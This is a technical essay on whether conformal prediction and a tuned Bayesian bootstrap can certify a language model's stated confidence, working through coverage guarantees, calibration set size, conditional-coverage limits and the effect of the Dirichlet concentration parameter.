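# Can Calibrated Bayesian Bootstrap Intervals Certify a Model's Stated Confidence?

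## What it would take to certify a model's stated confidence

Stated confidence is either the probability an AI system gives that its answer is right, or an interval it gives that is meant to contain the true value with a given probability. Two statistical methods can be used to check whether that confidence is trustworthy, using a sample of questions with known answers. Conformal prediction builds intervals from the sizes of a model's past errors, and the Bayesian bootstrap builds them by repeatedly reweighting past data at random. What either method could prove depends on some definitions and assumptions.

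Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions, each with a stated confidence of 95%, and an examiner finds that 950 of the answers are right. The model then answers another question with the same stated confidence, and someone has to decide whether to believe that figure.

Stated confidence can be this uniform in real models. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested three small open models on TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions. Their median stated confidence stayed between 0.90 and 0.95, while their accuracy ranged from 27% to 78%. The words "95% sure" are therefore weak evidence on their own. The examiner's 950 ticks are stronger evidence, but it is hard to say how far they justify confidence in the answer to question 1,001.

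### Calibrated probabilities and intervals with coverage

Take the probability form first. Write p for the stated probability, and let Z be 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. The model is calibrated if, for every value p that it states,

P(Z = 1 | stated probability = p) = p.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Meteorologists first studied this property in rain forecasts. The model in the example always states 95%, so calibration only requires that its long-run accuracy be 95%.

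Calibration alone is a weak requirement. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always states its own overall accuracy has zero calibration error, yet gives right and wrong answers the same score. Suppose nine questions in ten are easy and the model always gets them right, while it gets the hard ones right half the time. Its overall accuracy is 95%, so stating 95% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, even though that figure is too low for every easy question and far too high for every hard one. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, place this constant predictor at one extreme of the calibrated predictors. The other extreme is a predictor that gives each input its true probability, which nobody can estimate without assumptions about the data.

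The interval form applies when the answer is a number. Asked for the length of a river, a model might give "between 400 and 460 kilometres, 95% sure". The property to check here is coverage, meaning how often such intervals contain the true value. With X for the question, Y for the true value and C(X) for the interval, the usual target is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the allowed miss rate, 0.05 in this case, and 1 − α is the nominal level. The same definition works for a set of candidate answers to a question that has no numerical answer.

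A model's probabilities can be perfectly calibrated on questions where answer sets with 95% coverage are nearly useless. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a stream of yes-or-no questions whose answers are as unpredictable as a fair coin. A stated probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but answer sets with 95% coverage have to contain both "yes" and "no" on at least 90% of the questions, with a guess on the rest. Intervals can also have 95% coverage without justifying 95% confidence in any one of them. For example, a model could answer "between zero and a trillion" to nineteen questions in twenty and give an obviously wrong interval for the twentieth. Coverage would be 95%, but a reader could tell almost for certain whether each interval was right.

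Coverage also differs from calibration in that it only has to be at least the stated level, while calibration requires stated confidence to match accuracy. An interval that always contains the truth satisfies "at least 95%", but a stated probability of 95% on answers that are always right is off by five points. The two properties coincide only if one treats "the true value lies in this interval" as an answer with a stated probability of 95%, which is calibrated when coverage is exactly 95%.

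### What a certificate contains

The 1,000 marked questions can serve as a calibration set, which is a set of labelled examples kept out of training and used to compute a guarantee. If the model had seen these questions and their answers in training, its 950 successes would partly measure memory and would indicate little about its performance on new ones.

Most guarantees also need an assumption about how the examples arose. The stronger of the two common assumptions is that the examples are i.i.d., meaning independent draws from one distribution. An examiner who picks a question at random from a bank, puts it back and picks again produces i.i.d. questions. The weaker assumption is that the examples are exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution is the same in any order. If the examiner does not put the questions back, the draws are not independent, since no question can come up twice,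 but they are still exchangeable because every order is equally likely.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an example that fits neither way of sampling. Two answers are both right with probability 1/8, both wrong with probability 1/8, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 3/8. Swapping the answers doesn't change these probabilities, so the answers are exchangeable, but they are not independent, because a right answer makes the other more likely to be wrong. For infinite sequences, the two assumptions are nearly equivalent, by a theorem of Bruno de Finetti cited in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025). Calibration sets are finite, though, and while some guarantees hold under exchangeability, others need independence.

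A certificate is a numerical bound on error or miscalibration, stated with its assumptions and its chance of being wrong. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying language-model systems, describes the usual method, which is to draw N prompts independently from a specified distribution, count the k responses that show the desired behavior, and compute from k and N an interval for the true rate at confidence 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that the sample gives an interval that misses the true rate.

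Suppose a model makes no errors on 100 independent questions. If its true error rate were r, this would happen with probability (1 − r)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 3%. At any higher error rate the probability would be below 5%, so with δ = 0.05 the certified upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. The Clopper-Pearson bound extends this reasoning to k errors in n trials. It is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have probability exactly δ. For the opening case, with 50 errors in 1,000, the bound is 6.3%.

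An upper limit on the error rate is enough for someone worried only about overconfidence. Certifying that the model is calibrated also requires a lower limit. Splitting the same 5% between the two limits gives an error rate between 3.7% and 6.5%, so the stated "95%" is within about 1.6 percentage points of the truth. Gupta and colleagues define approximate calibration similarly, with a tolerance ε for the gap and a small probability of exceeding it. They also note that even the simplest calibrated predictor, the constant equal to overall accuracy, can only be approximated from a finite sample, so a certificate cannot have ε = 0.

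### Two readings of "95%"

On the frequentist reading, "95%" describes a procedure. Draw a calibration set, build an interval, draw a new question, see whether the interval contains the answer, then repeat the whole exercise from the start: at least 95% of the repetitions should succeed. On the Bayesian reading, "95%" is a degree of belief about this answer, given the data already in hand. The analyst begins with a prior (a distribution over the unknown quantities before seeing data) and a model of how the data arise, updates the prior on the data to get a posterior, and reads off an interval that holds 95% of the resulting probability for the next value. Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, write the two side by side:

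Frequentist: P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α, over random draws of Y₁, …, Yₙ₊₁, whatever distribution they come from.

Bayesian: P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C | Y₁, …, Yₙ) ≥ 1 − α, under the analyst's own predictive distribution.

The person facing question 1,001 wants both a degree of belief and a frequency to support it. Believing the model means adopting its 95% as one's own degree of belief, which philosophers describe as treating the source as an expert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* traces one reason for doing so to Frank Ramsey, who held that frequencies make a degree of belief reasonable. In his example, a person should expect a yellow toadstool to be unwholesome to a degree equal to the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

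A frequency has to be measured over some class of questions. Question 1,001 belongs to the class of all questions put to the model, the class of chemistry questions, and perhaps the class of long chemistry questions with a misleading premise. The model's accuracy may differ in each. This is the reference class problem, and the standard guarantee uses the widest class by stipulation. In a reply to readers of Jessica Hullman's blog post *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, Anastasios Angelopoulos stressed that the conformal guarantee holds only on average, over the calibration data as well as the new input and its answer. An interval procedure may therefore do very badly on some kinds of input and still meet the guarantee by doing better on others.

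Larry Wasserman has described Bayesian inference as the analysis of subjective beliefs, with no frequency guarantees. Gelman (2014) accepted Wasserman's account of frequentist inference but rejected the word "subjective", arguing that Bayesian probabilities are no more subjective than the normal distributions and logistic regressions in any frequentist textbook. Under either description, Bayesian inference depends on a model, and that dependence matters more for certification than the label.

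A toy example from Wasserman (2011), in *Frasian Inference*, shows how that dependence can lower coverage. The data are two observations from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean. The prior for the mean is normal with centre 0 and variance 1, so it acts like a third observation at 0. The Bayesian 95% interval for the next observation is therefore centred at two-thirds of the sample average and extends 2.26 to either side. If the true mean is 0, such intervals contain the next observation about 96% of the time. If the true mean is 5, the prior pulls the centre too low by 5/3 on average, and coverage drops to about 70%. The 95% figure is correct given the prior, since coverage averages exactly 95% over true means drawn from it.

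Bayesian intervals can pass the stricter test. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) generated 1,000 synthetic datasets with different true parameters, and about 5% of the intervals missed the true value. It then generated 1,000 fresh datasets for each of 20 parameters behind the misses, to check whether the method routinely fails at those values. The method missed only 4.49% of the time overall, and at most 54 times in 1,000 for any one parameter.

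The effect of a poor prior also tends to fade as data accumulate, but the effect of a wrong model of how the data arise does not. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) recounts a theorem of Kleijn and van der Vaart. Under a wrong model, the posterior still settles around the best-fitting parameter, but its spread need not match the real sampling error, and coverage can be arbitrarily far from the nominal level. Non-Bayesian intervals have the same weakness. *The Well-Tempered Likelihood* (2026) fits a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 to data whose standard deviation is 1.3. A nominal 95% interval for the mean then covers about 87% of the time, whether there are ten observations or ten million, because the interval and the error shrink at the same rate.

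Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, measured how a bad prior affects coverage, using data from 442 diabetes patients and 50 random splits into training and test sets. Nominal 80% Bayesian intervals covered 80.6% of test patients with a reasonable prior, but only 56.3% with a prior that strongly favored very little noise. A second experiment, on simulated data, is perhaps more worrying because overall coverage looked fine. The data came from five groups with different amounts of noise, but the model assumed the same amount in all of them. Coverage was 83.0% overall, but ranged from 52.2% in the noisiest group to 100% in the least noisy. Fong and Holmes still recommend reporting both Bayesian and conformal intervals, because they see the two as answers to different questions.

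### The argument for certification

A language model's "95% sure" reads most naturally as a degree of belief, and the wording doesn't guarantee that such claims are right 95% of the time in the long run. The argument for certifying it is that a statistical procedure external to the model can provide that guarantee using a calibration set. This argument has four premises, which the following sections test in this order.

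1. **The procedure has the coverage it claims.** For conformal prediction this is a matter of proof. The Bayesian bootstrap starts as a Bayesian method, so the worries above apply to it. Gibson (2025), in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap*, proposes tuning it on held-out data until its intervals cover as often as they should, and one has to ask whether a good score on the tuning data amounts to a guarantee.

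2. **What the procedure covers is what the model reports on.** An analyst can wrap a valid 95% interval around a model's numerical answers while the model goes on stating intervals of its own, half as wide. The guarantee then belongs to the analyst's interval. Probabilities raise a similar difficulty, since a model's confidence can mean the figure it puts into words or the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that which of the two looks better can change with the way one measures them, even when the answers are the same. A certificate for one is no certificate for the other.

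3. **The calibration set holds as much independent information as its size suggests.** Suppose the examiner's 1,000 questions come from 100 documents, ten questions to each, and the model gets all ten right when it understands the document and all ten wrong when it does not. The 50 errors are really 5 failures in 100 trials. The Clopper-Pearson bound rises from 6.3% to 10.2%, although the score is still 950 out of 1,000.

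4. **Deployment is exchangeable with the calibration set.** Question 1,001 has to be the kind of question that could equally well have turned up among the first 1,000. If the examiner drew those from school science and the new one concerns a drug interaction, the bound does not apply to it. Shen, whose certificates for small models rest on the Clopper-Pearson bound, describes them as void once the distribution shifts. Nor can the calibration set reveal such a shift by itself, since it contains only the old questions.

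## The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction

Conformal prediction satisfies the first premise of the argument for certification. The proof is short and requires no assumptions about how the model works or how the data are distributed. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the method in the late 1990s, and its most widely used version, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002.

### Split conformal prediction step by step

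Suppose a model estimates the lengths of rivers, and an examiner wants intervals around its estimates that contain the true length at least 90% of the time, so α = 0.1. The procedure has four steps.

1. Hold out a calibration set of n labelled examples.
2. Compute a nonconformity score for each example, a number measuring how badly the true answer fits the model's prediction. For rivers, the score can be the distance in kilometres between the estimate and the true length.
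3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new question, keep every candidate answer whose score is no larger than the threshold.

With n = 100, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 90.9, so the threshold is the 91st smallest score. If that score is 40 kilometres and the model predicts 430 kilometres for a new river, the interval runs from 390 to 470.

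The same steps produce sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) define the score as one minus the probability that the model assigns to the true answer, so the set contains every option to which the model assigns a high enough probability. They stress that the guarantee holds for any score, however poor. If the scores are random noise, the sets are random collections of answers, just large enough to reach the promised coverage. A good score makes the sets smaller.

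### Why the coverage holds

Put the new question's score, computed with its true answer, alongside the 100 calibration scores. If the 101 examples are exchangeable, every order of their scores is equally likely, and the new score is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, or any other rank up to the 101st. (Assume for now that no two scores are equal.) The interval contains the true answer exactly when the new score is no larger than the 91st calibration score, which happens when its rank among all 101 is 91 or lower. Therefore

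P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k/(n + 1) = 91/101 ≈ 0.901.

The formula uses n + 1 because the new score is ranked along with the n calibration scores. With 100 calibration examples, the 90th score gives coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, just short of the target, even though 90 of the examples score no higher. Rounding (n + 1)(1 − α) up to a whole number ensures that coverage is at least 1 − α, and the excess is less than 1/(n + 1). Tied scores can only raise the coverage.

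The guarantee relies on exchangeability only for the claim that all ranks are equally likely. This claim usually fails if the calibration set includes training examples, because their scores are too small and the new score tends to rank near the top. An exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues describes a subtler mistake, in which an analyst keeps whichever of two models has the smaller error on the calibration set and then computes the threshold on that same set. The choice favors the model that happened to do well on those examples, so the guarantee no longer holds. The ranks can also stop being equally likely if the deployment data differ from the calibration set.

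The threshold is finite only if n, the number of examples, is at least 1/α − 1, which is 19 for 95% coverage and 999 for 99.9%. At α = 0.01 with 98 examples, the threshold would be the 99th smallest of 98 scores, which does not exist, so the procedure sets the threshold to infinity and keeps every possible answer. With 99 examples, the threshold is the largest score.

### What one calibration set delivers

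The 90.1% in the example is a marginal guarantee, an average over repetitions in which the examiner draws a new calibration set each time. In practice the examiner draws one set, computes one threshold and uses it on thousands of questions. The realised coverage is the long-run share of those questions whose intervals contain the truth, and it depends on which calibration set the examiner happened to draw.

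If the scores are i.i.d. and continuous, the distribution of realised coverage is known exactly. Replace each score by the fraction of all possible scores that lie below it. These fractions are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever distribution the scores had. The fraction belonging to the threshold is the realised coverage, so realised coverage behaves like the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers. That quantity follows the distribution Beta(k, n + 1 − k), which is Beta(91, 10) in the example. (The same law also follows from Dirichlet-distributed gaps between the ordered scores.)

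| Calibration examples | Threshold | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 90% | Chance of coverage below 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91st score | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 45% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 901st score | 90.0% | 0.9 points | 48% | 2% |

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution. The lower tail gives the chance of drawing a calibration set that produces low coverage. A larger calibration set makes any shortfall below 90% smaller, but not less likely. With 1,000 examples, about 96% of the distribution lies between 0.88 and 0.92, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024), and Angelopoulos and Bates consider that size sufficient for most purposes.

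The guarantee is less reassuring for small miss rates. For α = 0.01, the minimum calibration set has 99 examples, and the realised coverage then follows a Beta(99, 1) distribution. About one such calibration set in twenty gives coverage below 97%, so the miss rate is more than three times the allowed 1%.

A data-conditional guarantee deals with this by bounding the miss rate that follows from the calibration set actually drawn, with a chance δ of being wrong. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that split conformal prediction has such a guarantee without any change to the method. With probability at least 1 − δ,

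long-run miss rate ≤ α + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For 100 examples, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 22%. Vovk also gives a sharper version, which agrees with the Beta distribution and lowers the bound to about 15%.

The sharper figure is the Clopper-Pearson bound for 9 errors in 100 trials. With the 91st score as the threshold, nine calibration scores lie above it, so nine of the hundred intervals would have missed. An examiner who marks a model's own answers fixes the rule in advance and counts the errors, whereas conformal prediction starts with a fixed number of errors and uses the data to set the rule. Vovk notes that the two calculations are similar. A data-conditional conformal guarantee is therefore the same kind of certificate as the one for the model with 50 errors in 1,000, and is subject to sampling error in the same way.

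An examiner who wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage can use the Beta distribution to choose a higher threshold. With 100 calibration scores, this is the 96th smallest instead of the 91st, and with 1,000 it is the 916th instead of the 901st. The higher threshold widens the intervals, but the extra width shrinks quickly as the calibration set grows.

This stronger guarantee requires i.i.d. data, while the marginal one requires only exchangeability. Suppose a bank contains 101 questions with different scores, and the examiner draws 100 of them at random without replacement. The draws are exchangeable, so the interval for the remaining question contains its true answer with probability 91/101. But once the 100 are drawn, only one question can remain, so coverage given the calibration set is either 0 or 1.

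Split conformal prediction is also unusual in having the stronger guarantee. Full conformal prediction, the original version of the method, uses all the labelled data for both training and calibration, and refits the model for every candidate answer. This makes better use of the data and keeps the marginal guarantee. But Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial score for which, at α = 0.1, nearly one in ten large datasets leads to prediction sets that never contain the true answer. They don't expect ordinary scores to behave this badly. According to *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022), no finite-sample result like Vovk's was known for any method other than split conformal.

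### Coverage for groups and for single questions

A data-conditional guarantee is still an average over questions, so it too can hold while coverage is poor for one group. In an extreme case from Angelopoulos and Bates, coverage is 90% because the prediction sets always contain the truth for 90% of people and never for the other 10%. No amount of calibration data rules this out, because the threshold only has to produce the right overall number of misses, regardless of which group they occur in.

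Vovk found a milder version of this in real data. He randomly divided 4,601 emails into training, calibration and test sets, and repeated this eight times. The allowed miss rate was 5%. The average miss rate on the test sets was 5.75%, but it was 3.6% for legitimate email and 9.1% for spam. The overall rate also varied between splits, from 4.1% to 7.7%. Some of that variation came from the calibration sets, which had 999 emails each, and some from the test sets, because a finite test set adds randomness to measured coverage (*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, 2025). At these sizes, each source contributes a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points.

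The ideal would be 95% coverage for every individual question:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x.

No useful method can guarantee coverage of at least 1 − α at every input for all distributions. Vovk proved this by building on a lemma of Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give a shorter proof. Suppose x is an input that has probability zero of being drawn, such as one exact value of a continuous measurement, and y is any answer, however absurd. A second distribution is identical to the real one except that, with a tiny probability ε, it produces x together with y. Under this second distribution the answer to x is always y, so a method with the guarantee must include y in its set for x with probability at least 1 − α. But a sample of n examples contains this added pair with probability at most nε, so samples from the two distributions are almost always indistinguishable.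 The method must therefore include y almost as often under the real distribution, and since ε can be arbitrarily small, the probability there must also be at least 1 − α. The same holds for every other y. If the answer is a number, the set has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. One could do as well by ignoring the data and returning every possible answer with probability 1 − α and no answer otherwise.

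Text questions are discrete, and each has some positive probability, but this does little to make coverage of a single question possible. Suppose a question has a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn and the calibration set has 1,000 examples. Changing the true answer to that question alone would alter the calibration data with probability at most 0.001. To guarantee coverage for that question, the prediction set must therefore contain any given answer with probability at least 1 − α − 0.001. Coverage of a single question is achievable only if that question appears repeatedly in the calibration set.

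A natural compromise is to ask for coverage in every sufficiently large subgroup. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) studied this in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, with medical patients in mind. Suppose we require 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients, however defined. A crude solution is to run conformal prediction with 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fall in a single subgroup of 10%, its miss rate is then at most 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method does better when the inputs are continuous. With normally distributed errors, any method's intervals must be on average at least 43% wider than the best 95% intervals. Later research has established similar limits for other targets, including the average answer at a given input (*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*,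 2025).

Given these results, an analyst can either assume something about the distribution, such as that the answer varies smoothly with the input, or name the groups in advance. With the first option, the guarantee depends on the assumption. The second is called group-wise conformal prediction. The analyst sorts the calibration examples into groups and computes a separate threshold for each. Exchangeable examples remain exchangeable within a group, so the rank argument still applies and each group gets its own marginal guarantee. The groups can even depend on the true answer, which is unknown for a new question. In that case, the analyst compares each candidate answer only with calibration examples that have that answer. When Vovk did this with the messages, the average miss rates became 5.10% for legitimate email and 5.15% for spam.

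However, each group can use only its own examples. If 1,000 questions are divided equally among 20 subjects, each subject has 50. At α = 0.05, the standard deviation of realised coverage is 2.7 percentage points within a subject, compared with 0.7 for the whole set. At α = 0.01, every subject would have an infinite threshold. Vovk advises against making groups so small that a typical one has fewer than about 100 examples.

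Barber and colleagues also allow overlapping groups, by giving each input the largest threshold of any group it belongs to. The intervals stay reasonably narrow if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data, but become too wide to be useful if it is too complex. Group-wise prediction therefore only partly solves the reference class problem. It can certify coverage for chemistry questions if someone defined them as a group, but coverage may still be too low for long chemistry questions with a misleading premise.

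### Bounding an expected loss

Every miss counts equally toward coverage, which suits questions with a single right answer. But if a model lists the side effects of a drug, a list that omits one of ten real side effects is better than one that omits nine, and both count as one miss. Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction to such cases by bounding an expected loss, which here can be the fraction of real side effects missing from the list.

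The analyst needs a setting λ that makes the output more cautious as it increases. In this example, a higher λ admits less probable side effects, so the list gets longer. Write Lᵢ(λ) for the loss on calibration example i. Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, state the conditions: the loss must never rise as λ increases, it must never exceed some known maximum B, and some value of λ must make it low enough. The rule is to take the smallest λ for which

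(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new question is then at most α if the examples are exchangeable. With 100 examples, α = 0.1 and B = 1, the calibration losses can sum to at most 9.1. The lists can therefore omit at most 9.1% of side effects on average in the calibration set if the expected share omitted for a new drug is to be at most 10%.

The extra B stands in for the new question's unknown loss. If the analyst knew that loss, the smallest λ that brought the average of all n + 1 losses down to α would depend symmetrically on all the examples, and by exchangeability the new question's expected loss would be at most α. Assuming the worst possible loss can only raise λ, and raising λ never increases the loss, so the bound still holds. Ordinary coverage is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The calibration set may then contain at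 most nine misses, which gives the 91st score again.

The rule requires a loss that never rises as the list grows, so it does not control some quantities people care about, such as the share of listed side effects that are false, which can go up or down. An expected loss of 10% could also mean either that every list omits a tenth of the side effects or that one list in ten omits them all. Snell and Griffiths also object that the rule, like the marginal coverage guarantee, controls an average over many unobserved datasets instead of the loss for the dataset at hand.

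## The Bayesian bootstrap and its tuned predictive intervals

The Bayesian bootstrap alone does not satisfy the first premise. Its intervals are approximately right in large samples, and Gibson's tuning often brings them closer to the nominal level, but neither guarantees coverage in finite samples. An analyst can get that guarantee by applying conformal prediction afterwards.

### Random weights on the data

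The ordinary bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, estimates how much a statistic would vary from sample to sample. The analyst draws n observations with replacement from a sample of size n, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times. Some observations appear more than once in a resample and others not at all, so each resample amounts to giving the observations random weights of 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on.

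Two years later, Donald Rubin replaced these with continuous weights. In the Bayesian bootstrap, the weights (w₁, …, wₙ) follow a Dirichlet(1, …, 1) distribution, which is uniform over all sets of n non-negative numbers that sum to one. One can generate them by drawing n independent numbers from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and dividing each by their total.

Suppose a model's errors on four rivers are 10, 20, 30 and 60 kilometres, with an average of 30. The four exponential numbers come out as 0.5, 1.5, 0.2 and 1.8, which add up to 4, so the weights are 0.125, 0.375, 0.05 and 0.45. The weighted average error is

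0.125 × 10 + 0.375 × 20 + 0.05 × 30 + 0.45 × 60 = 37.25 km.

A second draw, with weights 0.525, 0.15, 0.225 and 0.1, gives 21 km. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the averages forms a 95% interval for the model's true average error. These weights represent uncertainty about the distribution the sample came from, unlike the fixed weights that correct for a known difference between calibration and deployment.

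The method is Bayesian because the draws come from a posterior. The unknown quantity is the whole distribution F of the data, and the prior for it is a Dirichlet process, which has two ingredients: a guess F₀ at the distribution, and a number a that sets how many observations the guess is worth. After n observations, the posterior is another Dirichlet process, centred on

(a F₀ + n Fₙ) / (a + n),

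where Fₙ is the empirical distribution, which gives each observation probability 1/n. With a = 5 and n = 100, the guess makes up about 5% of the mixture. As a shrinks to zero, the guess disappears and the posterior places all its probability on the observed values, with Dirichlet(1, …, 1) weights. Hjort (1991), in *Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping*, derives Rubin's method as this limit.

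The limit removes the need to choose a prior guess, but no draw then gives any probability to a value outside the sample. In the river example, an error above 60 kilometres is impossible in every draw. If all the answers in a sample are right, every draw has an error rate of zero. Rubin warned in the original paper that both bootstraps rest on "somewhat peculiar model assumptions", and that users should consider whether these are reasonable.

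The case for trusting the intervals anyway rests on large-sample results. Lo (1987), in *A Large Sample Study of the Bayesian Bootstrap*, justified intervals for the mean, the variance and other quantities asymptotically. Hjort showed that five approaches, including both bootstraps and the classical normal approximation, agree to first order as the sample grows. In small samples they can differ. For a mean, the variance of the Bayesian bootstrap draws is s²/(n + 1), where s² is the average squared deviation from the sample mean, while the usual estimate of the sampling variance is s²/(n − 1). The Bayesian bootstrap's standard deviation is therefore 1% smaller than the usual standard error with 100 observations, but 23% smaller with four.

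These intervals also describe uncertainty about a property of the distribution, such as its mean, rather than about the next observation. Publishable Stuff (2015), a statistics blog, used the Bayesian bootstrap to fit a line to the heights of American presidents in order of office. The 95% interval for the slope runs from 0.04 to 0.35 centimetres per president. The next president's height is far less certain, because individual presidents differ from the fitted line by much more than a few millimetres. Stated confidence in a numerical answer is about an individual case, so a method for certifying it has to cover individual outcomes.

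### Gibson's method step by step

Gibson applies the Bayesian bootstrap to a fitted model, which can be anything from a linear regression to a neural network. Retraining on the data with each set of random weights would produce a slightly different model, and the spread of these models' predictions indicates how uncertain the fit is. To make this practical, Gibson replaces the retraining with a formula and the 1 in Dirichlet(1, …, 1) with an adjustable concentration c.

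1. Fit the model to n training examples by minimising the average loss. Call the fitted parameters θ̂.
2. For each training example zᵢ, compute the gradient gᵢ of its loss at θ̂, which gives the direction and strength of that example's pull on the parameters. Also compute the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how strongly the loss resists a change in the parameters.
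3. Choose a value of c and draw many sets of weights from Dirichlet(c, …, c).
4. For each set of weights, approximate the parameters that retraining would have given:

   θ̂_w ≈ θ̂ − H⁻¹ Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1/n) gᵢ.

5. Move the model's prediction for a new input x by the corresponding amount, which is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the parameters, multiplied by θ̂_w − θ̂. The collection of moved predictions forms the predictive distribution for x.
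6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a grid of values of c, score each on a held-out validation set, and keep the best.

The formula in step 4 is the influence function, a standard tool for estimating how a fit would change if some examples counted for more. The weighted gradients sum to zero at the retrained parameters θ_w. To first order, this sum is Σ wᵢgᵢ + H(θ_w − θ̂). Setting it to zero and solving for θ_w gives the formula, since the original gradients gᵢ sum to zero and subtracting 1/n from each weight therefore leaves Σ wᵢgᵢ unchanged.

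The formula is exact for an average. In the river example, the gradients are 30 minus each error, H is 1, and the first set of weights again gives 37.25 km.

Gibson offers two criteria for step 6. The first is the log-score, which is the average logarithm of the probability density that the predictive distribution assigned to the true answers. It is higher for narrow distributions concentrated near those answers. The second is coverage on the validation set, and the sensible reading is that tuning should bring it as close as possible to the nominal level. Gibson describes the tuning as maximising coverage, which taken literally would always select the widest intervals.

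### How far one parameter can stretch the intervals

The concentration c sets how uneven the weights are. A large c keeps them all close to 1/n, and a very small c gives almost all the weight to one example. For Dirichlet(c, …, c) weights, each weight has mean 1/n, and

Var(wᵢ) = (1/n)(1 − 1/n) / (nc + 1), Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ) = −(1/n²) / (nc + 1).

Both contain the same factor 1/(nc + 1). Substituting them into the formula for θ̂_w, and using the fact that the gradients sum to zero, gives

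Cov(θ̂_w) = H⁻¹ V H⁻¹ / (nc + 1), where V = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ.

The matrix H⁻¹VH⁻¹ is the "sandwich" covariance from classical statistics, which describes sampling error even when the model is wrong, and it does not depend on c. With 100 training examples, lowering c from 1 to 0.25 reduces nc + 1 from 101 to 26 and nearly doubles the standard deviation of every prediction. Raising c from 1 to 4 halves it. If the model's intervals are too narrow for one kind of input and too wide for another, no value of c can correct both, because changing c multiplies all the standard deviations by the same factor.

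The sandwich covariance also explains why c = 1 is special. At that value, the spread of the parameters matches their sampling error in large samples. Lopes, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification*, give a formula for the large-sample coverage of an interval for a parameter when the match is imperfect:

coverage = 2Φ(z√ρ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, z is 1.96 for a nominal 95%, and ρ is the ratio of the posterior variance to the correct one. For Dirichlet(c, …, c) weights, ρ is close to 1/c. Coverage is then 95% at c = 1, 99.4% at c = 0.5 and 83% at c = 2. Changing c amounts to counting each observation as c observations, so at c = 0.25 the method treats 100 examples as if they were 25. The resulting distribution is no longer the posterior that Rubin's limit produces. An analyst who tunes c to cover new outcomes has to give up accurate intervals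 for the parameters, unless the best value happens to be 1.

Such a trade is needed because the weights capture only uncertainty about the fitted prediction. Suppose the model is just the average of 100 outcomes whose standard deviation is 10. At c = 1, the reweighted averages have a standard deviation of about 1, so the 90% interval extends only 1.6 to either side. If the outcomes are normally distributed, this interval would contain the next outcome about 13% of the time.

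Adding outcome noise, the scatter of individual outcomes around the prediction, fixes this. With noise of standard deviation 10, the total standard deviation is about 10.05 and the interval has the right width. Gibson's formal definition allows for such noise because it averages full predictive distributions, and the figure comparing the influence formula with retraining includes observation noise. But the influence formula only shifts point predictions, and the listed steps omit estimating the noise. Computing the log-score also requires noise or some other smoothing, because a finite collection of point predictions has no density.

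Once the noise is included, c controls only part of the width. If the analyst overestimates the noise, no value of c can make the intervals narrow enough. If the analyst sets the noise at 5 instead of 10, the weights must supply the missing width, which in this example requires lowering c to about 0.003. Lowering c can increase the standard deviation from the weights to at most √(n + 1) times its value at c = 1, because nc + 1 approaches 1 as c approaches zero.

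Very small values of c cause a further problem, because the influence formula is a linear approximation. Gibson says its error is proportional to the square of the change in the parameters, and considers it accurate when c is around 1 or more and the sample is of moderate size. For example, a line through the origin fitted to the points (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 7) has a slope of 2. With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the formula and an exact refit both give a slope of 1.91. With weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, which are typical of draws with a very small c, the exact slope is 2.87, but the formula gives 2.21.

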